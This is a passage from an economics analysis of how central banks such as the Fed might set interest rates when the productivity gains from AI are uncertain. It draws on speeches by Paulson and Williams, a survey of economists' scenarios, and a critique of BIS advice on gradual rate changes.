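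A central bank that assumed 3% would be wrong by at most half a point on any of the three paths, while one that assumed the high path would be wrong by a full point if the low one occurred. Scenarios can therefore show which assumption limits the largest possible error, even if nobody can assign probabilities to them.

Paulson found that private forecasters were less worried about the range of outcomes than policymakers were. The spread of FOMC members' projections for the long-run rate had doubled since before the pandemic, to about 0.7 percentage points. The spread among private forecasters had stayed the same or narrowed, even though they disagreed much more about productivity growth over the next ten years. If these forecasters are underestimating the uncertainty about rates, bond prices could move abruptly when evidence favours one of the possible paths.

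A central bank may need years to find out which scenario it is in, so it cannot rely on the scenarios to set rates at its next meeting. Paulson's response to strong growth would depend on past inflation. If growth surged with inflation at 2%, she would be more comfortable waiting to see whether productivity explained it. If inflation had been above 2% for some time, she would give more weight to the possibility of overheating. She thinks Greenspan could be patient because the Fed had earned trust by bringing inflation down in the 1980s under his predecessor, Paul Volcker. This approach makes sense if inflation expectations are fragile, but a country with high inflation may have to forgo some real gains from a new technology.

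In her speech she says that, besides inflation itself, labour-market momentum and wage growth can show whether a surge in growth is creating inflationary pressure. In March she saw no sign that the labour market was adding to inflation.

John Williams, Orphanides's co-author in 2002 and now president of the New York Fed, explains in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (2026) why the evidence takes so long to arrive. US productivity growth over a year has ranged from −2% to 7%, while its trend has moved only between about 1.5% and 3%. Williams separates the trend from the noise with a Kalman filter, a statistical method that revises an estimate by a fixed fraction of each surprise. If the fraction were a tenth a year and growth jumped from 1.5% to 3%, the estimated trend would be only about 2.1% after five years. Williams first developed his model more than twenty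 years ago, and its estimates have tracked professional forecasts closely since. Forecasters were slow because the data revealed little about the trend, and a central bank with the same data is unlikely to be much faster.

Slow recognition of faster productivity growth also changes how that growth affects interest rates and inflation. In the New York Fed's model, if everyone recognises it at once, real interest rates rise immediately and inflation falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If people recognise it only gradually, real rates rise later and lower costs reduce inflation for some time. Williams concludes that a lasting improvement will at first look much like a temporary one.

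Williams declined to speculate about AI, and his main case may not fit it well. In his simulations, people are slow to notice that productivity has improved. In 2026, however, companies and investors have been expecting large improvements before the data show them. He mentions this possibility only in a note. A central bank using his results still has to judge whether the public's expectations lag the productivity data or run ahead of them.

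Money and Banking proposes deciding in advance which evidence would separate the scenarios. It draws on a survey in which economists forecast the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Their unemployment forecasts hardly differed, so the unemployment rate will not show which scenario is happening. Their forecasts of the share of working hours in which people use AI differed a lot, as did those of AI's share of electricity consumption. These figures measure use, however, and productivity could disappoint even if use spread quickly. In the same survey, disagreement about how capable AI would become explained only a tiny part of the variation in growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about how a given level of capability would affect the economy explained about fifty times as much.

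### Is the BIS advice sound?

This research gives some support to the gradual, data-dependent approach that Aldasoro and colleagues recommend, but their own argument does not directly justify it. They warn that AI makes the natural rates and the output gap harder to estimate, whereas Brainard's case for smaller responses rests on uncertainty about the effects of interest rates. The better answer to unreliable benchmarks is to give them less weight and keep responding firmly to inflation.

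Following the simplified difference rule could mean raising rates faster than the Fed has. With core PCE inflation at 3.3% and unemployment down from 4.1% to 4.0% in three months, the rule gives a rise of 0.7 points for the quarter. The Fed raised its rate by 0.25 points in September and held it in October. If the rule uses core CPI inflation of 2.4% instead, it gives a rise of 0.25 points, which matches the Fed's increase. A rule that doesn't use natural rates removes one source of disagreement, but the FOMC would still have to decide which price index to use.

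Relying on data does not by itself prevent mistakes. The FOMC of August 1970 had current data and a good forecast of output, but it still eased because it compared them with the wrong estimate of potential output. To avoid the same error, a central bank needs to say which figures it will rely on and how they would change its view. For example, rising wages and unit labour costs can be evidence against hidden capacity, even without an estimate of potential output.

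Money and Banking accepts gradual rate changes while the evidence is unclear, but only if the central bank moves quickly and decisively once it can tell the scenarios apart, and says beforehand that it will. Without that warning, investors may take a long series of small steps as a promise of more, and a sudden change could cause the kind of damage gradualism is meant to prevent.

The advice suits a central bank whose inflation is close to target and whose public expects it to stay there. Such a bank can try a small change, watch what happens and reverse it with little harm. The advice is riskier for the Fed or the ECB in late 2026. Orphanides and Williams found in separate work that when the public is still learning how inflation behaves, and the central bank may be wrong about the natural rates, the bank should respond more strongly to inflation than it would with perfect knowledge. Small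 rate increases can even loosen policy by accident if expected inflation rises by more than the policy rate.
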